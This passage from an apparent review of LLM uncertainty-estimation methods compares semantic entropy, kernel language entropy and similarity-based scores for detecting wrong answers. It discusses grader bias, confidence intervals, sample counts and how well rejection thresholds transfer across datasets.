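Answer length could create such a relation. Longer answers are more likely to fail an overlap threshold even when they are right, and they also tend to form more groups and share fewer words with one another. A score that rises with length would then seem to detect errors when it is partly measuring length. This bias could make both semantic entropy and word-overlap scores look better than they are. Asking for brief answers, as Nguyen and colleagues did, should reduce it.

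Their summarization results offer a limited check, because they graded the same outputs with two measures.

| Score | PRR, graded by BERTScore | PRR, graded by ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Heat kernel | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Average word overlap | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Nearest-neighbor entropy | 0.64 | 0.26 |

The heat kernel leads discrete semantic entropy by 0.19 under one grader and only 0.07 under the other, so the size of a lead depends heavily on the grader. But all four scores fall by a factor of about 2.5, and their order doesn't change. Switching to ROUGE-L gave the two scores based on word overlap no special advantage here. Both graders measure closeness to a reference text, so this check can't show how the scores would compare if answers were graded for factual accuracy.

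The results for nearest-neighbor entropy are another reason to suspect that the grading method affects the comparison. It beat the heat kernel on all six models, by 0.02 to 0.07, when answers were brief and graded by overlap. It ranked below the heat kernel when McCabe and colleagues used full sentences and a language-model judge, although they kept its recommended settings of ROUGE-L and $\tau = 1$. It still beat semantic entropy in both studies.

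The change in order and the heat kernel's reversal could each come from the grading or from the longer answers, since the studies differ in both. Grading both brief and full-sentence answers by word overlap and by a language-model judge would separate the two effects.

### How large the differences are

The gains from graded similarity are often smaller than the uncertainty in each AUROC. In Dong and colleagues' results, most 95% intervals are between ±0.04 and ±0.06, while the mixture's average gain is 0.027. The intervals for the mixture and semantic entropy overlap in all 32 combinations. On SQuAD with Llama 3 8B, for example, the AUROC is 0.715 ± 0.049 for the mixture and 0.655 ± 0.051 for semantic entropy.

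The two scores can differ even though their intervals overlap, because both rate the same answers to the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions tends to lower both AUROCs, so the difference between them is more certain than either value. The right test would be an interval for the difference itself. Winning 31 of 32 combinations is also unlikely to be due to chance, even though the combinations aren't independent, since they share questions and an entailment model.

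The reversal found by Nguyen and colleagues is less certain. The heat kernel scores 0.01 lower on three models and 0.03 lower on Phi-3-mini, and they report no intervals for these averages. For their own score they give margins of about ±0.004, based on three runs. These margins measure how much the result varies between runs, not how much it would vary with other questions. Intervals narrow with the square root of the number of questions, so going from ±0.05 to ±0.01 requires about 25 times as many questions.

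Most of the independent evidence also comes from fairly small models. Across the studies by McCabe, Dong and the two groups led by a Nguyen, the largest model is Qwen3-32B, which only Dong and colleagues tested. With that model, the mixture gained 0.004 on TriviaQA and 0.049 on SQuAD, about the same as with smaller models.

### Fewer samples

With five samples, discrete semantic entropy can take only seven values, because five answers can divide into group sizes in only seven ways. Ten answers can divide in 42 ways. With so few values, many questions tie, and a graded score can do better just by breaking those ties usefully. This may partly explain why Grewal and colleagues, who used five samples, found that average cosine similarity beat semantic entropy in all nine of their combinations. But a graded score can't help when all five answers are identical, and such questions become more common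 with fewer samples.

Sampling may not be worth the extra computation when there are only a few answers per question. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested average similarity on Llama 3.2 3B with five samples per question. Its AUROC was 0.758 on SQuAD and 0.793 on TriviaQA, while the probability of a single answer reached 0.836 and 0.841. The comparison is rough because the two scores were applied to different answers, and those scored by probability were more often correct. Nguyen, Gupta and Le found the reverse with ten samples, where the probability of a single answer averaged 0.638 and average cosine similarity 0.776. The value of sampling therefore seems to depend at least as much on the model, the questions and the answer format as on how the samples are compared.

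### Thresholds and other practical conditions

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks answers. A working system also needs a threshold above which it rejects an answer. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* tests whether such thresholds carry over to new questions. The study evaluates 19 scores on answers from Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, with five samples per question for the scores that use sampling.

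For each target share of errors to catch, the study set a threshold on 500 questions and measured the share actually caught on 1,000 others. The table gives the average gap between the target and actual shares, so 0.173 means a gap of 17.3 percentage points. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

| Threshold set on | Tested on | Semantic entropy, Llama | Kernel language entropy, Llama | Semantic entropy, GPT | Kernel language entropy, GPT |
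|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.035 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.076 |
| Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 0.065 | 0.062 | 0.029 | 0.056 |
| GSM8K | TriviaQA | 0.073 | 0.173 | 0.045 | 0.115 |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.054 |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.068 | 0.187 | 0.063 | 0.101 |

Kernel language entropy has the larger gap in nine of the ten comparisons, and the difference is greatest when a threshold is transferred between trivia and math. Among the other graded scores, eccentricity, which measures how far answers lie from their center in a space built from the similarity graph, transfers about as well as semantic entropy. The degree score and the eigenvalue sum do about as badly as kernel language entropy.

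Kernel language entropy also does worse when both sets of questions come from the same dataset. Tied scores are a likely reason. The method uses only the entailment model's labels, so many questions get exactly the same score and no threshold can separate them. Semantic entropy in this study uses token probabilities, which rarely produce exact ties.

The same study found that typing errors and earlier conversation made little difference to most scores. Prompts that told the model to sound confident harmed the scores more, though those based on agreement between samples were generally less affected than others. For long texts, the best approach was to split the text into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and have the model answer them again. Even then, the scores detected errors less well than on short trivia answers.

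Averaging several scores sometimes worked better than using the best single score. The study used 100 example questions to put 17 scores that need no training on a common scale, then averaged them. On TriviaQA, the average had a PRR of 0.74 with Llama, compared with 0.68 for the best single score, and 0.82 with GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.74. On GSM8K, the average was slightly worse than the best single score for both models.

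### Evidence for each method

For each method, the table lists the strongest result from researchers who didn't design it. "Texts" means a method needs only the sampled answers, so it also works with commercial models whose token probabilities are hidden.

| Method | Source of similarity | Access needed | Score for each | Best independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | Entailment labels, hard groups | Texts | Question | Rank 7–11 of 11 (McCabe and colleagues) |
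| Kernel language entropy, heat kernel | Entailment labels, five levels | Texts | Question | Rank 1–3 of 11 (McCabe and colleagues) |
| Kernel language entropy, mixture | Entailment labels, five levels and hard groups | Token probabilities | Question | AUROC above semantic entropy in 31 of 32 cases (Dong and colleagues) |
| Eigenvalue sum | Entailment probabilities | Texts | Question | Rank 1–3 of 11 (McCabe and colleagues) |
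| Average cosine similarity | Embeddings | Texts | Question | AUROC 0.776, semantic entropy 0.697 (Nguyen, Gupta and Le) |
| Semantic volume | Embeddings | Texts | Question | AUROC below semantic entropy in 14 of 16 cases (Phillips and colleagues) |
| Semantic density | Entailment probabilities | Token probabilities, or many samples | Answer | AUROC 0.03 above semantic entropy with one correct answer, 0.03 below with several (*Why Don't You Know?*) |
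| Nearest-neighbor entropy | Word overlap | Texts | Question | Rank 6 of 11 (McCabe and colleagues) |
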